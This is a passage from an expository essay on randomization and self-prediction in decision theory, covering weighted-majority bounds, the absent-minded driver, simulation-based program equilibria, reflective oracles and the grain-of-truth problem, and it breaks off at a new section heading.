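The randomized version keeps the same weights but predicts a rise with a probability equal to the share of the weight behind a rise. Let Fᵢ be the share held by the experts who are wrong on day i. The chance of a mistake that day is Fᵢ, so the expected number of mistakes is the sum of all the Fᵢ. Halving the wrong experts' weights multiplies W by 1 − Fᵢ/2, which is at most e^(−Fᵢ/2). Over all the days, then,

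(1/2)ᵐ ≤ n × e^(−(F₁ + F₂ + …)/2),

and taking natural logarithms shows that the expected number of mistakes is at most 2m ln 2 + 2 ln n, or about 1.39m + 2 ln n. Since 2 ln n is about 1.39 log₂ n, this is the same expression as before with 1.39 in place of 2.41. If there are 16 experts and the best one makes 20 mistakes, the deterministic version makes at most 57 mistakes, and the randomized version makes at most 33 on average. Charikar also shows that a gentler penalty than halving brings the factor on m as close to 1 as one likes, although the logarithmic term grows.

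Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, objects that a smaller upper bound doesn't prove better performance, since a cleverer proof might lower the other bound too. That is true in general, but here the program `contrary` limits how far any proof could lower the deterministic bound. Suppose the stock always moves opposite to a deterministic forecaster's prediction, so that the forecaster is wrong every day. Give the forecaster two experts, one who always predicts a rise and one who always predicts a fall. One of them is right each day, so the better one is wrong on at most half the days. No deterministic algorithm can therefore match the randomized one's guarantee of making less than 2 times as many mistakes as the better expert.

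The stock in this example depends on the forecaster's prediction. Yudkowsky attributes the gap to the randomized bound's assumption that the environment can anticipate everything about the algorithm except its coins. To show this, he imagines recording a string of quantum random bits and making two copies. The algorithm uses one copy for its coin tosses, and an adversary who chooses the outcomes gets the other. The algorithm makes the same predictions it would have made otherwise, but the adversary can now make every one of them wrong, so the better bound no longer holds.

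He also predicted that the deterministic version would do better on ordinary problems, where there is no adversary. If 70% of the cards in a shuffled deck are blue, someone who always bets on blue is right 70% of the time, while someone who bets on blue at random 70% of the time is right only 58% of the time. When one commenter on the post simulated experts who err independently, the randomized version made more mistakes on average, as predicted. Both versions did far better than their bounds.

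If the outcomes are the same, the deterministic and randomized versions have the same weights throughout, so they differ only when the randomized version follows the minority. Doing so adds a mistake on days when the majority is right and avoids one on days when it is wrong. The deterministic version therefore does at least as well in expectation exactly when the minority's shares of the weight on the first kind of day add up to at least as much as its shares on the second. This holds on average when each side's share matches its probability of being right. An adversary can prevent it by making the experts unanimous whenever the majority is right and almost evenly split whenever it is wrong.

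### Worst cases and unknown inputs

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson agreed in the comments that if you fix a probability distribution over inputs, some deterministic algorithm does at least as well as any randomized one, for the reason given at the start of this section. But he pointed out that randomness provably helps with some problems if you want to do well on every input.

Suppose a string of n bits contains exactly n/4 ones, either all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to find out which. Someone who knows a deterministic algorithm's code can work out which positions it will read and put zeros in the first n/4 of them, so in the worst case it has to read n/4 + 1 bits. An algorithm that reads positions at random has a one in four chance of finding a one each time, so it needs about four reads on average, whatever the string is. For a string of a million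 bits, the deterministic algorithm needs 250,001 reads in the worst case, while the random one still needs about four on average.

Another commenter, Don Geddis, accused Aaronson of switching standards by comparing a worst case with an average. He pointed out that a deterministic algorithm that alternates between the halves also needs only about four reads on average if the string is random. But Geddis averages over strings, while Aaronson takes the worst string and averages over the algorithm's coin tosses. Aaronson's average makes sense as long as the string doesn't depend on the coin tosses, and an algorithm can ensure this by tossing its coins after it receives the string.

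Yudkowsky did not dispute the mathematics. He wanted computer scientists to stop saying "in the worst case" and say instead that they were imagining a superintelligent adversary who can read everything in your mind except the bits labeled random. Aaronson answered that computer scientists imagine this adversary because they don't know which inputs will turn up, not because they think the world is hostile. Yudkowsky thought you should work with your probability distribution once you know it, which Aaronson called "an enormous 'once.'"

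The disagreement here is smaller than its tone suggests. An agent with a probability distribution over inputs can always, in principle, find a deterministic algorithm that it expects to do at least as well as a randomized one. But the randomized algorithm has a guarantee that holds even if the distribution is wrong. The value of that guarantee depends on how much the agent trusts its distribution, which the linearity argument can't settle.

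### When the environment predicts the agent

An agent that plays against a good predictor faces a real adversary. In the lopsided version of Matching Pennies, a predictable matcher wins nothing against such an opponent, while one who mixes does better. The linearity argument fails because the opponent's reply, and therefore the value of playing heads, depends on how often the matcher plays heads.

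Yudkowsky accepts this exception and gives the example of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows your source code. He adds that the random player isn't playing cleverly and wins only a third of the time, and that the coin just makes the opponent's intelligence useless. This seems right, but the exception is narrow. It applies only when the environment responds to a prediction of the agent, the response hurts the agent, and the coin tosses stay secret until it is too late to respond. A predictor might also penalize an agent for randomizing at all, in which case tossing a coin makes things worse.

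A commenter called Silas compared randomness to poison, which can benefit you "only if you use it on others." Four years later, a reader replied in *[SEQ RERUN] Worse Than Random* that if your memory is imperfect, your past and future selves count as others.

### When the agent cannot tell its situations apart

A coin can help a reasoner even when nobody is trying to outguess it. Suppose two copies of a program each have to choose A or B without communicating, and both win a dollar if their choices differ. If the copies are deterministic and receive the same input, they always make the same choice and win nothing. If each tosses a fair coin, they win half the time.

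The same thing can happen to a single agent that faces the same decision twice. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second highway exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

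He can't plan to continue at the first exit and leave at the second, because he can't tell which is which. His only deterministic plans are to leave whenever he sees an exit, which gives him 0, and to continue whenever he sees one, which gives him 1. Now suppose he continues with probability p, and randomizes afresh each time. He reaches the motel with probability p² and gets home with probability p(1 − p), so the plan is worth

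p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

A fair coin gives 1.25. The best choice is p = 2/3, which gives 4/3. He then ends up in the disastrous area with probability 1/3, at home with probability 2/9 and at the motel with probability 4/9.

Tossing a coin once, in the bar, would not help. Using it to choose between his two deterministic plans would give him a weighted average of 0 and 1, which is at most 1, by the linearity argument. Tossing a coin at each exit sometimes produces the sequence "continue, then leave", which is worth 4 but which he cannot carry out deliberately. A note on the dashboard would make the coin unnecessary, but Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such aids.

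They call the driver's condition absentmindedness, meaning that an agent can face the same decision twice in one course of events without being able to tell the two occasions apart. They prove, following John Isbell (1957), that in a decision problem without absentmindedness, randomizing at each decision never beats the best deterministic plan. For any decision structure with absentmindedness, there are payoffs that make randomizing strictly better. The agent doesn't have to be forgetful. In Isbell's interpretation, the decision-maker is an organization that gives the same instructions to many agents who act at different times.

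#### Reconsidering at the exit

Piccione and Rubinstein were mainly interested in a puzzle about what the driver should think when he reaches an exit. Suppose he planned always to continue. He will then see both exits, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one. Leaving now would give him 0 or 4 with equal chances, an average of 2, which is better than the motel. So he wants to change his plan, although he has learned nothing he didn't expect to. But if he is the kind of driver who leaves at exits, he must be at the first one, and he should continue.

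This is a problem of self-prediction, because the driver's belief about where he is depends on what he thinks he does at exits. If he thinks he continues with probability q, he expects to reach the second exit q times as often as the first, so he assigns probability 1/(1 + q) to being at the first. The analysis can continue in two ways, which lead to different answers.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is any paradox. On their view, the driver at an exit decides only what to do there, taking his behavior at the other exit as given. Leaving is then worth 4q/(1 + q) and continuing is worth (4 − 2q)/(1 + q). Continuing is better if q is below 2/3, leaving is better if it is above, and the two are equal at 2/3. This is the threshold rule of the previous section, and its only consistent forecast is q = 2/3, the plan that was best in the bar.

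The driver might instead suppose that the probability he chooses now will also apply at any later exit. If he planned to continue with probability 2/3, he assigns probability 0.6 to being at the first exit, and his best choice from then on is to continue with probability only 1/3. The one plan he would not want to revise this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth only 32/27, or about 1.19, when he makes it in the bar.

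Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, sort the replies to their article and find that most of them lead back to continuing with probability 2/3. They are not persuaded that this settles the matter, because each reply rests on its own assumption about what the driver controls. They also doubt that a rational agent can be assumed to have a coin. But if the driver does have one, everyone agrees that it raises his best expected payoff from 1 to 4/3 when he plans in the bar.

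### Programs that simulate each other

Absentmindedness also explains why a coin is useful to programs that predict each other by simulation. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) interviews Oesterheld, who worked out how to use one. In a program game, each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then acts. Oesterheld's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player either takes 1 dollar (defects) or gives the other player 3 dollars (cooperates). A player always earns 1 dollar more by defecting, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

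Two programs can cooperate by checking that their texts are identical, but a stray space in one of them makes both defect. A more robust method is to run the other program and copy its action. However, two programs that do this to each other loop forever.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks the loop by cooperating outright with a small probability ε:

```
grounded(opponent):
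    if random() < ε:
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return opponent(grounded)
```

If both players submit `grounded`, each simulation has probability ε of being the last. The probability of exactly k simulations is (1 − ε)ᵏε, and the average number is (1 − ε)/ε, or roughly 1/ε, which is 99 when ε = 0.01. The innermost copy cooperates and every other copy does the same as the one it runs, so both players always cooperate.

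A player can't gain by submitting a different program unless ε is above 2/3. Suppose the other program defects against `grounded` with probability q, which gains it q dollars on average. With probability 1 − ε, `grounded` simulates it and then defects with probability q, which costs the other player 3(1 − ε)q dollars on average. With ε = 0.01, a program that always defects gets 1.03 dollars on average instead of 3. The two copies of `grounded` are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) also points out. Oesterheld compares the program with tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

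`grounded` would fail if its coin tosses were chosen in advance and written into the program. Every copy runs the same code on the same input and, like the driver, can't tell how far along it is, so without fresh coins all the copies would do the same thing. Either they would all simulate, and the run would never end, or they would all cooperate outright, and the opponent could safely defect.

In a deterministic alternative, each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, two such programs find their proofs. Filan points out that this takes a fixed amount of work, whereas two copies of `grounded` go back and forth for longer when ε is smaller. But it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, while running one is easy.

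#### Three or more players

The coin may not make the programs halt if there are three players and each program simulates both of the others. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) further runs on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer calculate in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the chance of halting is then at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 1% for ε = 0.01.

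The solution is to have each program draw its simulation depth first. The program reads through a sequence of random numbers until it finds one below ε, and counts the numbers before it. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed. The programs it runs therefore get a lower count, so the simulations must end. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and a program that stores their results instead of repeating them has a finite expected running time that grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

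The programs in effect simulate a repeated game in which everyone can see the earlier rounds. If all the programs read the same random sequence, they can sustain almost any outcome the game allows in which each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. If each program has its own private sequence, they can sustain fewer outcomes. Cooper and colleagues characterize the equilibria of their own programs in this private setting, and prove that, under a mild condition about halting, no programs that rely on simulation can sustain the full range of outcomes possible with a shared sequence.

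They illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer alone can't stop a defector. The pirates' programs can sustain full cooperation with a shared random sequence but not with private ones, however many random numbers each pirate has. With private sequences, the first pirate can defect three-quarters of the time and still average more than 10.6 pieces, because the other two have no common seed to coordinate with, so they detect the defection independently and often fail to punish it together.

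### When a coin is the cheapest method known

The linearity argument also leaves out the work of finding the best option. Quicksort sorts a list by choosing one item, the pivot, dividing the rest into smaller and larger items, and sorting each group the same way. If the pivot is always the first item, sorting a million items that are already in order takes about 500 billion comparisons. With random pivots, the average is about 25 million for any list of a million distinct items. For each list, some sequence of pivots does at least as well as the random average. But the ideal pivot is the middle item, and finding it takes work that a random choice avoids.

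A deterministic algorithm can meet its worst input without an adversary. For example, people often give sorting programs lists that are already in order. One commenter made the more general point that if a deterministic algorithm is short, its worst input also has a short description, "the worst input for this algorithm". Simple patterns are common in the world, so such an input may turn up by accident. A randomized algorithm will run badly only if the coin tosses come out in a very unlikely way or an opponent knows them.

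Estimating a proportion is another example. A random sample of about 660 people is enough to estimate what fraction of the world's population has red hair, to within 5 percentage points and with 99% confidence, and the same sample size would be enough if the population were a thousand times larger. A deterministic rule for choosing 660 people might work as well, but only if the rule is unrelated to hair color. Someone who knows where red-haired people live can do better by sampling each region in proportion, which is the sort of improvement Yudkowsky has in mind.

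Yudkowsky quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that for every randomized method there is a nonrandomized one that "delivers better performance but requires more thought." For an agent with limited time, the better performance may not justify the extra thought. Yudkowsky grants this, but attributes it to the stupidity of particular deterministic algorithms rather than the power of randomness. He points out that programmers in these cases normally use a pseudorandom generator, which is deterministic, and that a better source of randomness wouldn't improve their results. Aaronson also likes to remove randomness from algorithms, but regards it as hard work that doesn't always succeed.

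Random sampling also helps an agent that studies itself. Suppose the agent wants to know how often its decision routine would say yes over a million possible inputs, but has time to run only 660 of them. If it takes evenly spaced inputs, the spacing may match a regularity in its code, and the estimate could be badly wrong. To rule this out by reasoning, the agent would have to understand the routine better than it does. With a random sample, the estimate will probably be within 5 percentage points of the true frequency, however the routine works.

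## How do reflective oracles let programs reason about themselves?

Programs that predict each other by simulation can loop forever. The program `grounded` avoids this by stopping at random. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid it by having programs consult an oracle instead of running each other. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question in a single step, even if no program could compute the answer.

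### Why a halting oracle does not help

The best-known oracle, the halting oracle, determines whether a given program will ever halt. A player with this oracle could predict any ordinary program by checking whether it halts and, if so, running it to see what it returns. But the oracle's answers don't cover an opponent that uses the same oracle. A stronger oracle could cover programs that use the halting oracle, but not programs that use the stronger oracle itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe the resulting hierarchy, in which each type of machine can answer questions about the types below it but not about its own type. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the same problem for learning, where an optimal predictor for the programs at one level needs an oracle from a higher level.

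An oracle that forecasts the programs that use it must give some answers at random. If it were deterministic, the diagonal argument would apply: `contrary` could call the oracle in place of `predict` and make the forecast wrong.

### The definition

The programs in this construction can toss coins with any rational bias and can call the oracle. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a program that halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1, and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. The query asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p, and the oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. M may call the same oracle while it runs.

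The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle always answers 0.

If the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, so the oracle may answer 0, answer 1, or choose between them with any bias. Each call is independent of all the others, even when calls repeat the same query. A table listing the probability of the answer 1 for each query therefore describes the oracle completely.

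A program can use the oracle to estimate another program's output probability without running it. If M returns 1 with probability 0.3, the oracle answers 0 at p = 1/2, 1 at p = 1/4 and 0 at p = 3/8. Further calls keep halving the interval, as in the search for a consistent forecast. But the program can't confirm that the probability is exactly 0.3, because at p = 0.3 the oracle may answer either way, even at random. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) explains that this freedom to randomize blocks the diagonal argument.

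Under the earlier threshold rule, a program acts only if the forecast is below 1/2. With an oracle, a program can follow this rule except when the forecast is exactly 1/2. In that case, its action depends on an answer that the oracle can randomize.

### The liar program

The simplest test is a program that asks what it will return and then returns the opposite:

```
liar():
    me = own source code
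    return 1 - oracle(me, 1/2)
```

Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. Then `liar` returns 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, so a would be 1 and `liar` would never return 1. If 1 − a were below 1/2, a would have to be 0 and `liar` would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so a = 1/2. The query is then a tie, and the oracle is allowed to toss a fair coin. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that every reflective oracle must answer 1 to this query with probability 1/2.

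The oracle's coin can be biased. If `liar` used the threshold 0.3 instead of 1/2, it would have to return 1 with probability exactly 0.3, so the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7.

The oracle still gives definite answers to other questions about `liar`. It always answers yes when asked whether the original version returns 1 with probability greater than 0.49, and always answers no when the threshold is 0.51. So any program, including `liar`, can accurately forecast what `liar` will do, as long as the forecast is a probability.

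### Why such an oracle exists

A reflective oracle must answer infinitely many queries. Each is easy to settle by itself, but the right answer to one can depend on the answers to others, so Fallenstein and colleagues find all the answers at once as a fixed point.

Their proof uses two infinite tables. The query table lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query. The value table lists, for each program, a candidate for the probability that it returns 1. A program halfway through its computation counts as a program too, so it has its own entry. The following rules turn any pair of tables into a new pair:

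- The query entry for (M, p) becomes 1 if M's value is above p, 0 if it is below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if the two are equal.
- If a program's next step is an ordinary computation, its value becomes the value of the program that remains after that step.
- If its next step is a coin toss, its value becomes the average of the values of the two possible continuations, weighted by the coin's bias.
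- If its next step is an oracle call, its value becomes the same kind of average, weighted by the query table's entry for that call.
- If it has halted with output 0 or 1, its value becomes that output.

Suppose the rules allow a pair of tables to stay unchanged. Then, by induction on the number of steps T, each program's value is at least the probability that it returns 1 within T steps, and at most the probability that it does not return 0 within T steps. If a program halts with probability 1, both bounds converge to the probability that it returns 1 as T grows, so its value equals that probability. The query table therefore describes a reflective oracle.

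The rules leave a choice only at ties, where they allow any value in an interval. The permitted updates to any pair therefore form a convex set, and an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some pair has a permitted update that leaves it unchanged. The proof also works when the answers to some queries are fixed in advance, so there is an oracle that gives those answers and meets the two conditions on all other queries.

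Kakutani's theorem would not apply directly if the tables listed the programs' strategies instead of the oracle's answers, because the strategies that different oracles can produce are not a convex set. *Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* gives an example in which a program asks whether a fair coin-tosser returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2. This is a tie, so the oracle can answer 1 with any probability a. If the answer is 0, the program plays move 3. If the answer is 1, it asks again and plays move 1 if the second answer is 1 or move 2 if it is 0. The three moves then have probabilities a², a(1 − a) and 1 − a. With a = 1 these are 1, 0 and 0, and with a = 1/2 they are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. No oracle produces the midpoint, which is 5/8, 1/8 and 1/4, because a² = 5/8 gives about 0.17 and 0.21 for the other two moves.

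If a program may run forever, the lower and upper bounds on its value may differ. The oracle then treats the probability that the program never halts as if it were split in some proportion between returning 0 and returning 1. This is useful for agents that must learn which program they are facing.

### An agent that makes one oracle call

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that follows causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would cause. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1. A program `world(a)` returns the outcome if the agent's output were replaced by `a`, and a utility function assigns each outcome a number from 0 to 1. If the agent is uncertain about the world, `world` can begin by drawing a hypothesis at random from the agent's beliefs.

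The agent can't safely run `world(0)` and `world(1)` to compare them, because other agents in the world might be running it. The agent can instead ask the oracle about a program that makes the comparison:

```
compare():
    gain = utility(world(1)) - utility(world(0))
    return 1 with probability (gain + 1) / 2, otherwise 0

agent():
    return oracle(compare, 1/2)
```

Let U₁ and U₀ be the expected utilities of actions 1 and 0. `compare` returns 1 with probability (U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2. If U₁ is larger, this probability is above 1/2, so by the definition of a reflective oracle, the agent takes action 1. If U₀ is larger, the probability is below 1/2 and the agent takes action 0. If they are equal, both actions are optimal, so the oracle's answer doesn't matter.

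For example, suppose action 0 earns the agent 20 dollars and action 1 earns 15, and let utility be dollars divided by 20. `compare` returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The oracle answers 0, and the agent gets 20 dollars.

The agent passes the text of `compare` to the oracle without running it, so the agent halts after one oracle call, and any world program can safely contain it. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the third, and so on.

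### Agents that meet other agents

The same construction works when the world contains several of these agents. Each agent's `compare` runs the world with that agent's output replaced and the other agents' programs unchanged. The programs refer to one another's source code, which the recursion theorem allows. Fallenstein and colleagues regard players as no more special than "rocks or clouds", and in their model an opponent is part of the environment, whereas classical game theory starts with a list of players.

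The agents' probabilities of taking action 1 form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets its two conditions on the agents' queries. When it does, every agent takes only actions that are best against what the others do, as an equilibrium requires.

In the lopsided version of Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let x and y be the probabilities that the matcher and the mismatcher play heads. The matcher's utility is its winnings divided by 3, and the mismatcher's utility is 1 minus the matcher's. The matcher's `compare` returns 1 with probability (1 + 2y)/3, which is above 1/2 when y is above 1/4. The mismatcher's `compare` returns 1 with probability 2(1 − x)/3, which is above 1/2 when x is below 1/4.

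If y were above 1/4, the oracle would make the matcher always play heads and would then have to make the mismatcher always play tails, so y would be 0. If y were below 1/4, the same steps would make y equal to 1. So y must be 1/4, and a similar argument shows that x must be 1/4 too. When y is 1/4, the matcher's query is a tie, and the definition alone allows any answer. But if x were anything other than 1/4, the oracle's answer to the *mismatcher's* query would be wrong.

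For any equilibrium of a game with two actions per player and rational payoffs, there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play that equilibrium. The construction fixes the answers to the agents' queries at the equilibrium probabilities. These answers are correct because the agents are in equilibrium, and the answers to all other queries come from the proof that reflective oracles exist.

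### From an equilibrium to an oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues also derive an oracle from a game. They take a finite set of n queries in which each program calls the oracle at most B times, and only about queries in the set. They then construct a game with n(2B + 1) players in which every Nash equilibrium gives correct answers to all n queries.

Each query (M, p) has a main player, and the oracle will answer 1 with the same probability that this player plays 1. The player gets p if it plays 0. If it plays 1, its average payoff is the probability that M returns 1. It therefore plays 1 for certain if that probability is above p, and 0 for certain if it is below.

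M may call the oracle several times on the same query, and each call must return an independent answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability a, a program that calls it twice and returns 1 only if both answers are 1 will return 1 with probability a². A main player makes only one move, which can't supply two independent answers. The game therefore gives each main player B copies, and M's calls read the copies' moves.

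A variant of Matching Pennies between each copy and an auxiliary player keeps the copy's probabilities equal to the main player's. The copy wins if it matches the auxiliary player. The auxiliary player wins if it matches the main player and the copy doesn't. If the copy played 1 more often than the main player, the auxiliary player would do best by always playing 0, and the copy would then switch to 0. If the copy played 1 less often, both would switch to 1. In equilibrium the copy must therefore play 1 exactly as often as the main player.

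`liar` has one query and makes one call, so its game has three players. The main player gets 1/2 for playing 0. For playing 1, it gets 1 if the copy plays 0 and 0 if the copy plays 1. If both play 1 with probability a, the main player's average payoff from playing 1 is 1 − a, and the only equilibrium has a = 1/2.

Any method for finding Nash equilibria can therefore find the answers for such a set of queries. Finding these answers is no easier than finding an equilibrium, because an oracle for the agents' queries also gives an equilibrium.

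### The oracle supplies the coins

Each agent chooses its action by returning the answer to a single oracle call. The oracle can answer randomly at ties, which lets the agents play mixed strategies without tossing a coin to choose an action.

Reflective oracles give a new answer to why a player would mix in the right proportions. The matcher is still indifferent between heads and tails, but it plays heads a quarter of the time because with any other proportion the oracle would give a false answer to another player. This moves the puzzle more than it solves it, since the oracle is defined so that all its forecasts are consistent. The construction's contribution is that this definition requires only true forecasts of programs, without referring to players, rationality or equilibrium.

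An agent can't easily control how the oracle breaks a tie. Suppose the matcher calls the oracle 100 times with the same query and plays heads if any answer is 1. The equilibrium still requires it to play heads with probability 1/4. If a is the probability that the oracle answers 1 on each call, then (1 − a)¹⁰⁰ must equal 3/4, so a is only about 0.0029. Leike and colleagues note that a deterministic optimal policy always exists, but that programs with a reflective oracle typically can't compute it.

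The oracle's draws must be independent. Suppose the mismatcher makes the same oracle call as the matcher and plays the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always repeated its answer to a given query, the mismatcher would win every time, like the adversary with a copy of the quantum bits. With a fresh draw for each call, the mismatcher learns only what the matcher *might* have played. All the agents share an oracle, so they agree on every probability, but no agent can use it to learn the outcome of another agent's draw.

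The agents also reason causally. Unlike two copies of `grounded`, two of these agents will defect in Oesterheld's Prisoner's Dilemma even if they are exact copies, because each one's `compare` changes only its own move. The oracle makes an agent's forecasts accurate, but it doesn't determine what the agent should hold fixed when it considers a different action.

### Choosing among oracles

`liar` has only one consistent answer, but other programs have several. *A Correlated Analogue of Reflective Oracles* describes a program that asks the oracle whether it will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2 and then returns the answer. It returns 1 exactly as often as the oracle answers 1, so the oracle may always answer 0, always answer 1, or give each answer half the time. The same three forecasts were consistent for the person considering a training plan. All three kinds of oracle are reflective,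 and the definition gives no reason to prefer one.

In a game with several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines what the agents do. In Nash's coordination game, the players settle on (a, α) under one oracle and on (b, β) under another. Because both players rely on the same oracle, they can't expect different equilibria and end up at (a, β). Wyeth and colleagues write that the oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs.

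The construction solves the coordination problem by assuming that the agents share an oracle. It doesn't explain how they would come to share one, and each oracle's answers are reliable only for programs that use that same oracle. A shared oracle may also select the mixed equilibrium, which is worse for both players than either of the other two equilibria.

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) proposes a way to select a better reflective oracle. In its example, each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with exactly the probability that the other does. Any probability from 0 to 1 is consistent if both players have it, and Garrabrant wants the oracle under which both always cooperate. He selects for Pareto optimality, which means that no one's outcome can be improved without making someone else worse off. If this rule counted every program the oracle serves, it would rule out no oracles,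 because for every program with a utility function there is another with the opposite one, and every change would make someone worse off. Garrabrant therefore ignores third parties that the players' programs don't refer to. His rule chooses only among consistent oracles, so it can't help causal agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for whom mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

*A Correlated Analogue of Reflective Oracles* instead lets the answers to different queries depend on each other. The oracle draws all its answers together at random, and each answer must be correct conditional on having been drawn. In Nash's game, such an oracle could toss one fair coin to choose between (a, α) and (b, β), giving each player an average of 1.5, which independent draws can't achieve. The resulting behavior is a correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a recommended move and gains nothing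 by ignoring it.

Mixing two correlated oracles always gives another correlated oracle, which is not true of ordinary reflective oracles. Approximate correlated equilibria can be computed in polynomial time, and the post conjectures that the same holds for approximate correlated oracles with finitely many queries. However, no query to a correlated oracle may depend on its own answer, which rules out `liar`.

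### What a program can compute

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities. If one could, then a program P could compute, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1 when asked whether P is more likely to return 1 than 0. P could then return 0 if the oracle is more likely to answer 1, and return 1 otherwise. P uses no randomness, so the oracle would have to answer 0 or 1 with certainty. An error of up to 1/3 is small enough to tell these two cases apart, so P would always return the opposite of the oracle's answer, making that answer false.

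A program can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists but don't show how to find one. Leike and colleagues give an algorithm that searches for one. It lists all the queries, and at stage k it has tentative answer probabilities for the first k, rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps and checks whether the results already contradict the answers. If they don't, it adds a query and refines the rounding. If every way of continuing fails, it backtracks.

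Each stage has only finitely many candidates, and because a reflective oracle exists, at least one path never fails. The algorithm therefore changes its choice only finitely many times at each stage, and its answers converge to a reflective oracle. You can stop it and read its current answers, but you can't tell whether it would have changed them later.

Reflective oracles also can't, in general, decide which programs halt. Consider a program that runs some other program P and then returns 1. If P halts, the oracle will answer 1 at the threshold 1/2. But it may also answer 1 if P runs forever, so that answer doesn't show whether P halts. Leike and colleagues prove that no method for deciding halting works with every reflective oracle.

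A program can compute the answers exactly if the questions are restricted enough. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a computable oracle that gives accurate answers about programs that use it, as long as those programs finish quickly enough.

Agents built on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power and logical omniscience, meaning that they know all the consequences of their own beliefs. No real agent has either, and Demski and Garrabrant list these requirements as a major limitation. Lewis and Richardson's dispute with Scriven was about whether a predictor and an avoider can both finish their calculations. This question doesn't arise with a reflective oracle, because each answer takes one step however long the programs involved would run. Demski and Garrabrant defend using models that nobody could run, since these can clarify problems that real agents also face, but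 they warn that an idealization can remove what one wants to understand. A reflective oracle shows what consistent self-prediction would look like for an agent with nothing left to compute, but a real agent must predict its next action before it has finished working it out.

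## Can an agent learn about a world that contains itself?

The agents in the previous section knew one another's source code. A learner has to work out from its observations what kind of world it is in and which other agents are in it.

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns probabilities to what will happen next. The learner gives each hypothesis a weight, its prior probability. After every observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights so they sum to 1. The learner's forecast, called the mixture, is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts.

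If the true hypothesis μ starts with weight w, the mixture ξ assigns every sequence of observations x at least w times its true probability:

ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x).

Suppose a forecaster loses log₂(1/p) bits when it has given probability p to what then happens. By the inequality, the mixture's total loss can exceed the true hypothesis's loss by at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the sequence is. If w is 1/1,000, the limit is about 10 bits. Forecasts that differ from the true probabilities add to this excess on average, so the mixture's forecasts must approach the true probabilities.

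If w is 0, the inequality guarantees nothing. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the true environment, including the other agents in it.

This condition is hard to meet because a mixture is usually more complex than the hypotheses in it. Suppose a learner considers every program that makes its forecasts within a million steps. Averaging all those forecasts takes far more than a million steps, so the learner isn't one of the programs it considers. Unless there is some shortcut, none of those programs describes a world that contains a second learner of the same kind, or a world that reacts to what the learner is about to do.

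Adding the learner to the list doesn't help, because the longer list has a different mixture and so produces a different learner. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this loop for two players. If the second player adds the first player's strategy to its hypotheses, its best strategy may change to one the first player has not considered. If the first player then adds that strategy, its best strategy may change too. The players need a class of hypotheses that is a fixed point, meaning it already contains the agents that learn with it.

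Unlimited computing power doesn't remove the problem. AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the actions that do best on the weighted average. But AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses don't include a world with another AIXI in it.

### What a grain of truth guarantees

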